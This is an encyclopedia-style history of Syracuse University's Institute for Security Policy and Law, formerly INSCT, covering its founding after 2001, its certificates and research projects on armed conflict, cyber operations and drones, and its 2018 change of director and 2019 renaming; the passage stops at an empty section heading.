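# The Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law: from counterterrorism centre to wider security institute

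## How the institute was founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001

The Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law (SPL) is a research and teaching centre in New York State. Its members study how governments respond to war, terrorism, espionage and disaster, and teach law and graduate students, who can earn a certificate from the institute in addition to their degree. William C. Banks, a law professor, founded it in 2003 as the Institute for National Security and Counterterrorism (INSCT), a name it kept until autumn 2019. James E. Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, took over from Banks in 2018 and was still director in November 2026, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Institute for Security Policy & Law Hosts Akmal Ali L'06 for Discussion*.

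The Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law describes itself as a collaboration between the College of Law and the Maxwell School of Citizenship and Public Affairs, with help from other departments. The College of Law provides the institute's offices, and the Maxwell School trains public officials and social scientists. Roughly speaking, the law professors teach what a government may lawfully do about a threat, and the Maxwell professors teach how agencies, armies and states behave when they face one.

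### Two bodies of law

National security law governs how a government may use force, gather intelligence, keep secrets and act in emergencies. Syracuse University's course catalogue starts the subject with the powers of the president, Congress and the courts, then covers the legal authority for military force, intelligence operations and public access to security information. Much of the debate in the field is about who decides. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief, but it leaves much of the boundary between their powers undefined.

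The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how wars may be fought, such as whom soldiers may attack and how they must treat prisoners and civilians. For a single air strike, a Pentagon lawyer may need national security law to determine whether the president may order it and the law of armed conflict to determine whom it may hit.

States wrote most of the law of armed conflict with wars between states in mind. In its *2009-2010 annual report* (2012), INSCT argued that the traditional rules do not directly regulate wars between states and non-state armed groups, which it called the dominant form of warfare in the new century. That is a strong claim, since the Geneva Conventions of 1949 do set some minimum rules for conflicts in which one side is not a state. But those rules are limited, and their limits became more important after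 the attacks of 2001.

### From Banks's classroom to a back office

Banks was a long-standing member of the law faculty by then. According to Conrad's *William C. Banks Named Interim Dean of College of Law* (2015), Banks earned a first degree from the University of Nebraska and law and master's degrees from the University of Denver, and was appointed at Syracuse in 1978. Banks also became a professor of public administration at the Maxwell School, and in 1998 received a named chair for excellence in teaching. Banks began teaching national security law at Syracuse in 1987, and recalled in INSCT's *Annual Report 2017* (2017) that the most pressing threat at the time was nuclear war.

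Banks also wrote *National Security Law*, one of the leading casebooks in the field, with Stephen Dycus and Peter Raven-Hansen. A casebook is a textbook for an American law course, built around court decisions and other legal documents that students learn to argue from. Few law schools then taught national security law, and professors elsewhere could build a course around the book.

The fullest account of what happened next is *How 9/11 changed academic programming at Syracuse University*, published in September 2016 by the student newspaper, The Daily Orange. Banks received more than 100 media queries in the first few weeks after the attacks. Meanwhile, Hannah Arterian, then a candidate for dean of the College of Law, came across some of his earlier writing before the two met. She became dean in July 2002 and proposed that the college set up a national security institute led by Banks. Banks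 told the newspaper that he agreed the first time she asked.

The Daily Orange lists three questions that the project was meant to answer. The first was how a country goes to war without a declaration. Congress never declared war on al-Qaeda, but in September 2001 it passed a resolution authorising the president to use force against those responsible for the attacks, and lawyers have argued over its reach ever since. The second was how to fight an enemy without borders, since al-Qaeda had members in many countries but no state of its own. The third concerned the rules of engagement, which set out when and against whom soldiers may open fire. All three questions had practical importance for law students who expected to work for the government. One such student, Michael Vozzo, watched the towers fall on a television in the law school lounge in his first year and later went to work for the Department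 of Defense.

INSCT started with a staff of two, a director and an office coordinator, according to its *Annual Report 2007-2008* (2012). Brendan Gilbert, another early student, remembered it as more of a think tank than an institute, a group of aspiring lawyers in a back office on the second floor of the old law building. INSCT awarded its first 12 certificates in 2004, including one each to Vozzo and Gilbert.

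These are the recollections, fifteen years later, of people who were fond of the institute, and INSCT reprinted part of the article in its own annual report. They may well make the founding look more deliberate than it was. According to the same article, Mehrzad Boroujerdi, a Syracuse political scientist, had urged the university to pay more attention to the Middle East before 2001, but nobody had taken the idea seriously. After the attacks the university wanted a Middle Eastern studies programme, but it had only one specialist on the region in religion, one in political science, and none in the history or language departments. The attacks also created demand for national security law, which the university could meet at once because Banks had already taught the subject for fourteen years.

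### The Maxwell School joins

According to the older and more detailed accounts, the College of Law founded INSCT alone in 2003, with Arterian's support, and the Maxwell School became a co-sponsor in the 2004–05 academic year under its dean, Mitchel Wallerstein. The institute's 2009–10 report and Syracuse University's *Faculty from Institute for National Security and Counterterrorism publish 'Combating Terrorism'* (2007) both give this order. Several other accounts, including Conrad and INSCT's annual report (2014), describe the institute as a joint venture of the two schools from the start.

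The difference shows in INSCT's next events, several of which dealt with subjects that were not mainly legal, though lawyers had plenty to contribute to them. In 2005 it held a symposium called "The War on Terrorism: Round II" with the holder of a Maxwell chair in business and government, a post that had gone to Montgomery Meigs, a retired army general. The main speakers were Tom Brokaw of NBC News and Ellen Tauscher, a member of the House Armed Services Committee. INSCT also held a workshop on citizens, soldiers and the state with Maxwell's Campbell Public Affairs Institute. Speakers at a 2006 conference on the "war of ideas" against violent extremism included the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior Treasury intelligence official. By contrast, a symposium on Iran's nuclear programme, held in the same period with the *Syracuse Law Review*, dealt with the legal implications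 of striking first.

Maxwell students also did policy work for INSCT. In the summer of 2005, a team of master's students in public administration wrote a report on legal controls on explosives for the House Homeland Security Committee. According to INSCT, the committee used the report in drafting a bill to regulate the sale of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that terrorists have used to make bombs. The next summer, another team studied the national stockpile of emergency medical supplies.

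The clearest classroom example was Perspectives on Terrorism, a course that three departments listed jointly. In spring 2008 David Crane taught the law portion, Michael Barkun the political science and David Bennett the history. Wallerstein and Keli Perrin, INSCT's assistant director, designed a course on homeland security and first taught it that same term. The two schools had also shared a partnership with a counterterrorism institute in Herzliya, Israel, since autumn 2005.

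INSCT's first full-length book came out of the same arrangement. Banks, Wallerstein and Renée de Nevers, a professor of public administration at Maxwell, wrote *Combating Terrorism: Strategies and Approaches*, which Congressional Quarterly Press released in November 2007. It discusses why terrorists strike and what might be done about the causes, then examines the government's tools, from law enforcement and intelligence to military force, with attention to disaster recovery and the news media. The book is mainly about how well these tools work in practice, such as whether wiretaps help. Whether a wiretap is legal is a question for *Counterterrorism Law*, a casebook for law students that Banks published with Dycus and Raven-Hansen the same year. INSCT drew on expertise in both the law and the practice of counterterrorism for New Battlefields/Old Laws, a project on the law of armed conflict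 that it launched at about this time.

### Three certificates

Students meet the institute mostly through its certificates of advanced study, short graduate qualifications that they earn alongside a law or master's degree.

The oldest programme, in national security and counterterrorism law, dates from 2003 and takes 15 credits. In the INSCT years students chose two base courses, such as National Security Law or Counterterrorism and the Law, added three electives, and wrote a research paper of at least 25 pages. Electives ranged from the prosecution of terrorists in civilian courts to graduate courses on weapons of mass destruction. Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law's *Certificate of Advanced Study in National Security and Counterterrorism Law* (2026) shows the same balance, with six required credits and nine elective ones. For its first twelve years the programme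 was formally a "curricular program" of the law school. New York State's education department recognised it as a certificate of advanced study in 2015, according to INSCT's *Annual Report 2016* (2016).

The certificate in security studies came next, in 2005–06, after the Maxwell School had joined. It requires 12 credits, made up of two foundation courses on security policy, history and law, and two electives on narrower subjects such as peacekeeping or nuclear proliferation. It brought INSCT a different group of students. Of the 30 people who earned it in 2008, only five were also taking a law degree. Most of the others were studying public administration or international relations, and one was finishing a doctorate in history.

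The third certificate, in postconflict reconstruction, covers rebuilding a country after a war. Syracuse University announced it in May 2010 in *New certificate program in post-conflict reconstruction to begin next fall*, and the first students enrolled that autumn. Students combine coursework with professional experience and can specialise in areas such as humanitarian relief, the rule of law or reconciliation. INSCT aimed the certificate at people who wanted careers in reconstruction and international development. Of the ten students who completed it in 2016, six were on a transatlantic programme that leads to an American and a European master's degree.

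### Counting the graduates

INSCT counted 470 alumni in April 2013, 514 in May 2014 and 592 in May 2016, and by April 2019 the institute had awarded more than 700 certificates. INSCT was probably counting certificates rather than people in its alumni figures. The 470 is exactly the sum of the graduates of the three programmes (185 in law, 232 in security studies and 53 in postconflict reconstruction), and some students earn more than one certificate. For example, at least two names appear in both of the graduating classes of 2008.

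Yearly figures are patchier, and they give a less even picture.

| Year | Law | Security studies | Postconflict reconstruction | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 12 | not yet offered | not yet offered | 12 | The Daily Orange |
| 2008 | 23 | 30 | not yet offered | 53 | INSCT |
| 2010 | 13 | 29 | not yet offered | 42 | INSCT |
| 2013 | 19 | 32 | 16 | 67 | Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law |
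| 2016 | 12 | 26 | 10 | 48 | INSCT |
| 2017 | 12 | 18 | 3 | 33 | INSCT |

Sources differ on the total for 2016. The Daily Orange gave 43, the institute's online timeline gives 54 "successful candidates", and the annual report's figures for the three programmes add up to 48. Nobody has explained the difference. The figure of 48 looks the most reliable because it is broken down by programme, and because the 2016 figures for law and security studies, with the 2017 graduates added, fit the running totals in the next year's report.

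Whichever figure is right, all of the net growth between 2004 and 2016 came from the two later certificates, which owe much of their teaching and most of their students to the Maxwell School. The Daily Orange compared its figure of 43 with the 12 certificates awarded in 2004 and found that the number had nearly quadrupled, and Banks told the paper that interest in the subject was still growing. But all 12 certificates in 2004 were in law, and INSCT awarded 12 law certificates again in 2016. The law programme had grown in between and then shrunk back. Its cumulative total rose from 112 in 2010 to 185 in April 2013, which implies 54 certificates in 2011 and 2012 together, more than in any other two years on record. By 2017 the two later certificates were shrinking too.

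## What the institute worked on under William Banks, 2007–2018

New Battlefields/Old Laws, INSCT's signature project, grew out of the war in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, when Israel fought Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group with thousands of rockets. Banks was then on a university campus in Herzliya, north of Tel Aviv, the home of INSCT's partner, the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism. The Maxwell School's *Banks discusses new battlefields, old laws in Jerusalem Post* (2017) reports his recollection that the legal framework used in Israel and the West was plainly ineffective "because the fighting was of a new kind". The two institutes launched the project in late 2006.

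### Soldiers, civilians and everyone in between

The Hague Rules of 1907, early treaty rules on how armies may fight, extend a soldier's rights to militia members who answer to a commander, wear a sign visible at a distance, carry their weapons openly and obey the laws of war. Such fighters may lawfully shoot enemy soldiers. An enemy who captures them must hold them as prisoners of war and may not try them merely for fighting. Roughly, everyone else is a civilian, and soldiers may not attack a civilian who takes no direct part in the fighting.

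Members of non-state armed groups rarely pass these tests. Many wear no uniform and live among civilians, so soldiers struggle to tell whom they may shoot. The fighters also have little legal incentive to behave better, because a government can usually prosecute captured rebels for murder even if they attacked only soldiers.

Civilian deaths are a further problem because commanders must call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the rule sets no ratio. When a group stores rockets in an apartment block, the commander has to weigh the advantage of destroying them against the expected harm to the people who live there.

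The project's web page, Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law's *New Battlefields/Old Laws*, presents the matter from the state's side. It says that such groups leave a defending state little choice but to respond in ways that kill many civilians, and that critics then accuse the state of violating norms that do not fit the war. Many humanitarian lawyers would reply that the rules do cover this kind of war and that the state simply objects to what they require. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which neither Israel nor the United States has joined, bans the use of human shields but says that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians.

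### From proposals for reform to yearly workshops

INSCT initially aimed to restate the law of armed conflict so that it fit these wars, to suggest policies for fighting them, and to examine the human rights questions that arise when fighters shelter among civilians.

The partners partly disagreed about whom new rules would be for. In *'New rules for new wars'*, Lappin reported on a two-day preparatory conference in Herzliya in 2007. Banks hoped to find incentives that might bring armed groups "to the table", and admitted that this was the hardest part. Boaz Ganor, head of the Herzliya institute, thought it unimportant whether terrorists respected international law, and wanted democracies to settle their own moral limits. He gave the example of Israeli commandos who disguise themselves for raids. The law requires soldiers to be identifiable, but Ganor argued that the disguise allows a precise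 strike with less risk to Palestinian civilians, so the rules on uniforms needed "fine tuning". That is a much smaller change than a restatement of the law, and it mainly helps the state.

The public launch followed in Washington on 8 October 2007, in the centenary year of the Hague Rules. According to Syracuse University News' *Syracuse University’s INSCT presents ‘New Battlefields, Old Laws’ conference* (2007), the agenda included whether to recognise non-state fighters as lawful participants in war and where private security contractors fit. The speakers included David Crane, a Syracuse law professor and former chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, and Daniel Reisner, who had headed the Israeli military's international law department. James Ross of Human Rights Watch gave the lunchtime address.

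From 2008 the project met every September in Herzliya, as part of the Israeli institute's annual conference. The 2010 workshop was on counterinsurgency, in which an army fights rebels while trying to win over the population. Human rights law and the host country's own law may then apply alongside the law of armed conflict. In 2013 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the traditional guardian of the Geneva Conventions, co-sponsored the workshop. Military lawyers and academics worked through a scenario that raised questions about whether soldiers may kill an enemy they could capture, how much civilian harm is excessive, and what precautions a commander must take during a complicated operation. These questions were about applying existing rules, and the workshops had by then moved some way from the reforms INSCT had discussed in 2007.

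The 2014 workshop turned to American law, with a debate on Congress's September 2001 resolution on the use of force. Nathan Sales, a Syracuse law professor, argued that Congress should amend it to let the president use force against terrorist groups before they attacked the United States. Jennifer Daskal of American University argued against him. A small majority sided with Sales in an informal vote, according to INSCT's *Annual Report 2014-2015* (2015). In 2017 Sales became the State Department's coordinator for counterterrorism.

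### The book

Columbia University Press published the project's first book, *New Battlefields/Old Laws*, in 2011, with Banks as editor and ten contributors. Banks (2011) argued that the Hague Rules, customary law and the treaties made since 1949 no longer account for non-state groups that wage long campaigns of terrorism, or even for more conventional insurgent attacks. He concluded that changing patterns of conflict were forcing a re-examination of the law.

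The essays also deal with paramilitaries, child soldiers, civilians who join the fighting and private military firms. This breadth helps the argument by showing that the problem is wider than terrorism. An armed contractor guarding a government convoy can be as hard to classify as a part-time insurgent. But the book is a collection of debates rather than the restatement that INSCT had set out to write.

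Oxford University Press published a second collection, *Counterinsurgency Law*. Five of its ten contributors had taken part in the 2010 workshop, so the yearly meetings evidently helped produce the books.

### Playing a government for a day

The September 2015 workshop was among the project's most practical work. It covered UN Security Council Resolution 2178, adopted a year earlier, and foreign terrorist fighters, who leave home to join groups such as Islamic State. The resolution requires states to criminalise travelling abroad for terrorism and funding or organising such travel. It also calls on them to develop ways to prosecute, rehabilitate and reintegrate those who return.

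After a panel discussion, the participants played the government of an imaginary European state. In the scenario, Islamic State was still fighting in Syria and Iraq, and a group of European fighters was reportedly planning a large attack in its home country. Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, played the prime minister. Michèle Coninsx, president of the European Union's judicial cooperation agency, played the interior minister, and David Scharia, a lawyer with the Security Council's counterterrorism staff, played the chief prosecutor. Others played the defence minister, justice minister, national security adviser and military chief of staff. Orit Adato, who had run Israel's prison service, played the head of prisons, and Rohan Gunaratna, a terrorism scholar from Singapore, played the head of de-radicalisation programmes.

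The casting reflects the legal problems that returning fighters pose. A returning fighter is usually a citizen on home soil, so the law of armed conflict is of little help and the government has to rely on police, courts and prisons. Much of the evidence is in a war zone where its investigators cannot go, and the fighter may recruit others in prison. Resolution 2178 requires states to act but leaves most of these problems for them to solve.

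INSCT called the scenario prescient because of the Brussels attacks of March 2016. The Paris attacks of November 2015, two months after the exercise, fit it at least as well. INSCT students later wrote a report on foreign fighters for the Security Council's counterterrorism staff.

In 2016 participants at the workshop discussed when a state may use force in response to attacks by non-state terrorists. The UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence after an armed attack and does not specify that the attacker must be a state. But the attackers are on some state's territory, and that state may not have agreed to foreign air strikes. The United States had faced this problem in 2014, when it told the UN that it could strike Islamic State in Syria because the Syrian government was unable or unwilling to stop the group. Some governments and many lawyers reject that argument because it lets the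 state using force judge whether the other state has done enough.

INSCT counted the September 2017 meeting as the tenth workshop, which is correct if the count starts with the first in Herzliya and excludes the Washington symposium. Its theme was how peacetime crises, including epidemics and financial crashes, increasingly raise the same issues as war. The press was more interested in the older subject of war itself. That month The Jerusalem Post's *Armed ISIS children can be targeted, legal experts say* reported that Islamic State's mass arming of children made it necessary to reconsider how to apply the laws of war.

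Through the Herzliya partnership, INSCT also sent a group of students to study there each summer, ten in both 2008 and 2015. The core of the programme was a three-week course on counterterrorism. Gerald Cramer, a Syracuse alumnus, paid for travel and lodging in the early years, and another donor, Carol Becker, later funded more places. From 2014 some students also took a short course on the Israeli-Palestinian peace process at Mitvim, an Israeli foreign policy institute.

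INSCT also had looser links with Muslim partners. According to the Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law, INSCT hosted a workshop on Islam's contribution to the rules of war, and in December 2014 it co-hosted another in Riyadh with a Saudi research centre, the United States Institute of Peace and an Italian criminal law institute.

### Cyber operations

In June 2015 INSCT hosted a two-day workshop in Syracuse on economic cyber espionage, the theft of companies' secrets over computer networks, often by or for foreign states. Its co-sponsor was the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Tallinn, Estonia. The speakers included a former inspector general of the US National Security Agency, a civil liberties lawyer and a researcher from Fudan University in Shanghai. They discussed who does the spying and how, what governments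 and companies think of it, and which technical and legal defences exist.

The Estonian centre then invited INSCT to Tallinn in October for a workshop on human rights in cyberspace. INSCT co-sponsored this one, and the centre's researchers wrote the report. The participants debated, among other things, whether a state's human rights treaties bind it when it acts online against people abroad. This matters for surveillance because an agency can read a foreigner's email from inside its own country.

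INSCT contributed to the discussion around *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, mainly through these two events. The manual, published by Cambridge University Press in 2017, is a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. INSCT wrote that it had worked with the Estonian centre "on the creation of" the manual, but the contributions it listed were the 2015 espionage workshop and later symposia. An international group of experts wrote the manual at the centre's invitation, under the direction of Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College. Schmitt had spoken in Syracuse, as had Liis Vihul, who managed the project for the centre. The workshop may have helped them test ideas on espionage. The manual concludes that peacetime cyber spying does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might.

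INSCT built a smaller cyber project itself, a searchable database called CyberINS that scored cyber incidents for their "national significance". The software gave points for six attributes: the victim, the attacker and motive, the action, the asset, the corrective action and the impact. INSCT said that this produced a true measure of national risk. That claim seems too strong, because the points depend on a judgement of how much each attribute should count, and the weekly government bulletins the database drew on mostly list software flaws, many of which nobody has used in an attack.

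### Troops on American soil

*Soldiers on the Home Front*, which Banks wrote with Stephen Dycus of Vermont Law School, came out in January 2016. It is the two professors' work, though INSCT promoted it heavily. It covers what the US military may do inside the United States. An 1878 law generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law, but Congress has made exceptions, above all for insurrections, and state governors can call out the National Guard under separate rules.

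Banks and Dycus trace the history of court decisions, statutes, military orders and martial law. The founders feared that a strong army would endanger democracy, and Banks describes the public's later attitude as a "cautious embrace". Soldiers can save lives and restore order when a disaster overwhelms civilian agencies. Governments have also used them to break strikes, put down riots and imprison citizens in wartime. Banks thought any future excesses would most likely come at the direction of civilian leaders.

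The authors want the roles of the regular forces, the reserves and the National Guard settled before the next crisis. They call for transparent, widely understood military orders more than for new laws. This is practical advice, since orders are quicker to write than statutes and a commander in a flood needs to know what is allowed. It is less convincing as a safeguard against the danger Banks himself identified, because a president who wants to misuse troops can also rewrite the orders.

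### War crimes in Syria

The Syrian Accountability Project, a student organisation at the College of Law, collected evidence of crimes in the Syrian civil war. Crane oversaw the project, and INSCT supported it. The students used open sources, such as news reports and videos, and matched each incident to the law it might have broken: the Geneva Conventions, the statute of the International Criminal Court or Syria's penal code. They sent the results to bodies that might prosecute, including the UN.

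In March 2016 the project published *Looking Through the Window Darkly*, a study of 142 alleged incidents of rape and sexual violence between 2011 and 2015. It describes the victims, the perpetrators and the types of violence, and attributes crimes to forces on all sides. The students rightly called it a snapshot. Most victims of wartime rape never report it, so prosecutors can use the 142 cases as starting points but not to establish how common the crime was or which side committed it most.

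The project moved much faster after the gas attack on Khan Shaykhun, a town in Idlib province, on 4 April 2017. *Idlib Left Breathless* appeared 15 days later, with a timeline of the attack and an account of the law on chemical weapons. It concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. That was a firm conclusion to reach so quickly from public material, but international investigators also held the government responsible that October. The project published a paper on the siege of Aleppo a week after *Idlib Left Breathless*.

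Crane also worked on Syria outside the institute. In January 2014 he co-wrote the "Caesar Report" on alleged war crimes by the Syrian government, and he later lobbied for an international body to preserve evidence. The UN General Assembly created one in December 2016, and INSCT gave Crane part of the credit.

### Veterans and drones

In November 2015 INSCT and Syracuse's Institute for Veterans and Military Families published *Missing Perspectives*, with support from Google. Corri Zoli, INSCT's director of research, wrote it with two researchers from the veterans institute. More than 8,500 service members took part in the multi-phase study, which asked about their military service, education and move into civilian work. In the report's preliminary findings, respondents most often cited education benefits as their reason for joining, and they thought service had most improved their work ethic,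 teamwork and leadership. A majority said the military had encouraged their interest in further education and prepared them for it.

The sample is large, and the answers are useful to a university that wants to recruit veterans, but they are people's own judgements of their past. Someone who says the army taught them teamwork may be right, though a survey of service members alone cannot show how they would have turned out if they had not served.

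INSCT led the work on civilian drones. Keli Perrin, its assistant director, ran a website called Domesticating the Drone that followed drone legislation in all 50 states. In January 2017, INSCT's project on drone law and policy was one of six university projects that shared more than $230,000, most of it from a New York State fund for reviving the upstate economy. Banks was the principal investigator. The project aimed to create a legal framework for drones in the state that would protect safety and civil liberties while promoting industry, goals that can conflict.

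Policymakers, lawyers and engineers met at a workshop that March. The main difficulty was pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airspace, so a state may have no power to ban flights over houses. It has a stronger case for forbidding filming through a bedroom window, since privacy is traditionally a subject of state law. The participants discussed which state rules would survive a challenge and how to warn people that a drone is watching them. Later that month INSCT held a public forum in the nearby village of Fayetteville to explain the current rules and gather residents' views for the study.

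### The journal

Scholars of national security law founded the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy* in 2003, with support from a committee of the American Bar Association. INSCT joined as co-publisher in 2009, first with the McGeorge School of Law in California and then with Georgetown Law, and Banks became editor-in-chief. The journal sends submissions to expert reviewers, whereas students edit most American law journals and choose the articles. INSCT described it as the only peer-reviewed journal devoted wholly to security law and policy.

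The journal gave INSCT influence over a field well beyond its own staff. INSCT also planned to publish papers from both of the 2015 cyber workshops in it. One issue opened with an article by Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge, who argued that ordinary federal courts can try terrorism cases and suit American values best. The journal's yearly symposium covered terrorism trials in 2015, public health in 2016 and migration in 2017.

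### How far the work had spread

In 2008 INSCT still described its focus as national security and counterterrorism, with the law of armed conflict and homeland security in New York State as newer additions. In 2017 it reported that the threats Banks listed for a successor also included cyberespionage, surveillance, public health, disaster management and immigration.

Some projects were only loosely connected to security. INSCT and two Maxwell School centres shared a $160,000 grant to evaluate how the State Department had built an alliance of governments and companies to promote cleaner cooking stoves in poor countries. Perrin was assessing privacy risks for a university team that had won $344,184 from the National Science Foundation to study local electricity markets. Partners and available money probably explain much of this range of work, since the veterans study, the drone project and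 the stove evaluation each depended on one or the other and none specifically required a counterterrorism institute.

The institute still worked on terrorism. In the same year students were studying programmes against violent extremism, and INSCT had joined an international project on the return of foreign fighters. But when New Battlefields/Old Laws met again in Herzliya in September 2018, with Banks as co-chair, its subject was disasters. The papers dealt with epidemics, cyber disasters and the gaps in the law that such emergencies expose.

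## The change of director and the new name, 2017–2019

Banks opened INSCT's 2017 annual report with a letter about his final year as director, in which he listed the threats his successor would have to think about. The list included newer subjects such as cyberespionage and public health, as well as relations between soldiers and civilians and "areas of the law just being defined", such as drones. It did not include artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the items are branches of law rather than threats, and INSCT was already working on nearly all of them, so the list is a better guide to INSCT's work in 2017 than to what was coming.

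Banks thought the biggest challenge would be finding the resources to grow, and he promised to spend much of his last year on it. INSCT would teach more short courses to people not studying for a degree, and more online classes like the cybersecurity course that his colleague William Snyder had developed. Banks counted the certificates among the institute's main achievements, but the number awarded each year had fallen by about half since 2013, which may help explain why he was looking for students elsewhere.

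The next director would also have fewer senior colleagues in the law school. Nathan Sales had already gone to the State Department, and David Crane announced his retirement in March 2018, according to the institute's *About the Institute for Security Policy and Law*. Banks was stepping down too, so within about a year INSCT had to replace or do without three of the law professors behind its work on terrorism and war crimes.

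### A judge takes over

On 7 May 2018, Syracuse University College of Law (2018) announced that James E. Baker would succeed Banks. Baker took over that July, with a professorship in the law school and a courtesy post at the Maxwell School.

Banks had taught at Syracuse for four decades, whereas Baker had spent most of his career in government. Baker told the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises federal agencies on management, that he joined the Marine Corps after picking a recruiting brochure off the floor of his college post office. He served as an infantry officer, worked for Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and became a lawyer at the State Department. Syracuse University College of Law's *Hon. James E. Baker* also lists posts as deputy legal adviser and legal adviser to the National Security Council, where the president and senior officials decide foreign and military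 policy. The council's legal adviser tells them whether their proposals are lawful, work that many INSCT students hoped to do.

Baker then became a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. It hears appeals from courts-martial, which try service members under military criminal law, after an appeal court within the defendant's own service has ruled. The president appoints its five civilian judges to 15-year terms with the Senate's consent.

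The court chooses most of its cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces* (2022), at least two judges must vote to hear a convicted service member's appeal. The court must also review any death sentence that a lower court has upheld, and any case that a service's top lawyer sends to it. In the year beginning October 2020, it received 344 petitions and granted 52. In Baker's time, the Supreme Court could directly review only the cases that his court had taken, so a refusal usually ended a service member's ordinary appeals.

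Baker served on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces from 19 September 2000 to 31 July 2015, according to the court's *Judges*, and was chief judge for the last four years, a post that passes by seniority. He wrote more than 250 opinions, on subjects such as evidence, criminal procedure and the constitutional rights of service members. His years at the National Security Council were closer to what INSCT taught than these criminal appeals were. He had also written *In the Common Defense*, a 2007 book on national security law, and co-written an earlier book on covert action (secret operations that a government does not admit to).

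Baker came to AI late, and credited his friend Jason Matheny with convincing him that it would transform national security. Matheny had headed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies and which Baker advised after leaving the court. Baker said he felt a duty to teach students what they needed to know rather than what he happened to know.

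Baker worked on AI and national security law as a fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2017–18. In March 2018 he gave a talk there on the subject, which MIT published under the subtitle *A Dangerous Nonchalance*. The talk led at least one scholar to become interested in AI, according to a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence Law and National Security*. Syracuse announced Baker's appointment two months after the talk and did not mention AI.

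In the announcement, Baker said he would continue INSCT's research, teaching, public service and policy analysis. He also wanted to expand its "portfolio of sponsored programs", which at a university usually means work that outside bodies pay for, and to take up "critical, emerging challenges" with colleagues across the campus. By contrast, Banks had planned to raise resources through extra teaching. Craig Boise, the law dean, thought Baker could transform how people study and teach the subject.

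Much of the institute stayed as it was. Robert Murrett, a retired vice admiral, remained deputy director. He had taken up the post in June 2011, according to Syracuse University's *INSCT welcomes new deputy director, Vice Adm. Robert B. Murrett* (2011). Before that he had been director of naval intelligence and run the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images. At Syracuse he taught defence strategy, partly by taking students to the Gettysburg battlefield to play the officers and soldiers who fought there.

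The three certificates also continued, and students still went to Israel in the summer of 2019. That September Banks spoke in Herzliya at the first meeting of a project on how wars end, with Islamic State as the case study. Syracuse University College of Law's *Institute for Security Policy and Law Expands Its Mission* records that the organisers held the panel in memory of Gerald Cramer, who had paid for many of the students' trips.

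### Five fellows

INSCT named five distinguished fellows on 29 April 2019, the clearest early sign of Baker's plans. *INSCT Welcomes Five National Security Experts as Distinguished Fellows* (Walls, 2019) gives their titles and careers.

| Fellow | Field at INSCT | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bunnell | Homeland security | Law firm partner; former top lawyer at the Department of Homeland Security |
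| Rajesh De | Cybersecurity and data privacy | Law firm partner; former top lawyer at the National Security Agency |
| Avril Haines | National security policy and law | Researcher at Columbia University; former deputy director of the CIA |
| Amy Jeffress | National security law and transnational criminal law | Law firm partner; former counsellor to the attorney general |
| Lala Qadir | Emerging technologies | Law firm associate working on AI; former clerk to Baker |

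Two of the five titles concern technology and none refers to terrorism, although De had been counsel to the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks. Qadir had the most technical background of the group, with published research on nanotechnology and military energetics (the chemistry of explosives and propellants).

Four of the five worked at large law firms, and Baker chose them partly for that reason. He wanted their help in setting up a course on private national security law, which he described as a fast-growing field that students had too little chance to learn. A company may need a lawyer in this field if it wants to export sensitive equipment, if hackers have stolen its customers' data, or if a foreign investor wants to buy it and a government committee must first review the sale. The company's lawyer has to know the same law as the government lawyers on the other side.

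The fellows were also to lecture, advise students on careers and comment on the curriculum and research. Haines and Bunnell both spoke at the law school in October 2019, Haines on giving and receiving legal advice about national security, and Bunnell on careers and the government's approach to cybersecurity. All five fellows had demanding jobs elsewhere, so they could add expertise and contacts more easily than regular teaching. They did not fill the gaps that Crane and Sales had left in the full-time faculty.

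### The new name

Conrad (2019) announced the new name on 11 November 2019 in *Newly Renamed Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law Expands Mission*. The institute's own history dates the change to October 2019 in one entry and "officially" to November in another. Perhaps the university settled on the name in October and waited a few weeks to publicise it, but neither entry explains the difference.

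The old name gave the institute's subjects as national security and counterterrorism. The new one keeps "security", without "national", and adds "policy" and "law", the specialities of its two sponsoring schools. Conrad said the new name reflected how much the institute's topics and activities had grown since 2003, and its flexibility in dealing with new problems.

Baker said that the new identity recognised "the essential interdisciplinary nature of contemporary security challenges". He spoke of continuing the institute's mission, but the headline above his remarks described the mission as expanding. His reason fits the words "policy and law" well but does not explain the timing, since the Maxwell School had already been a sponsor for about fifteen years.

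David Van Slyke, the Maxwell dean, came closest to explaining why the new name left out "national". He said that policy, law and governance shape "human security around the world" as well as the security of the United States. Human security means people's safety from dangers such as violence, hunger and disease, which can threaten them even when their country has no enemy. On that view, rebuilding a country after a war is security work whether or not it makes Americans safer.

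Boise explained the new name in terms of jobs. He was excited about the move into emerging technologies, the private practice of security, and diversity in the intelligence community, because changes in these areas were transforming the workplaces students would enter. This is the most concrete of the three explanations and the best guide to what the institute meant to do next, but it would have justified almost any broader name.

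None of the three said that terrorism had become less important, but it no longer defined the institute. In 2017 INSCT called itself a centre for the study of "national and international security and terrorism". SPL now uses almost the same description but omits "and terrorism". One of the certificates still has counterterrorism in its title, as does the first of the six research areas listed on SPL's website. None of the six research areas has emerging technologies in its title.

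### Which topics were new

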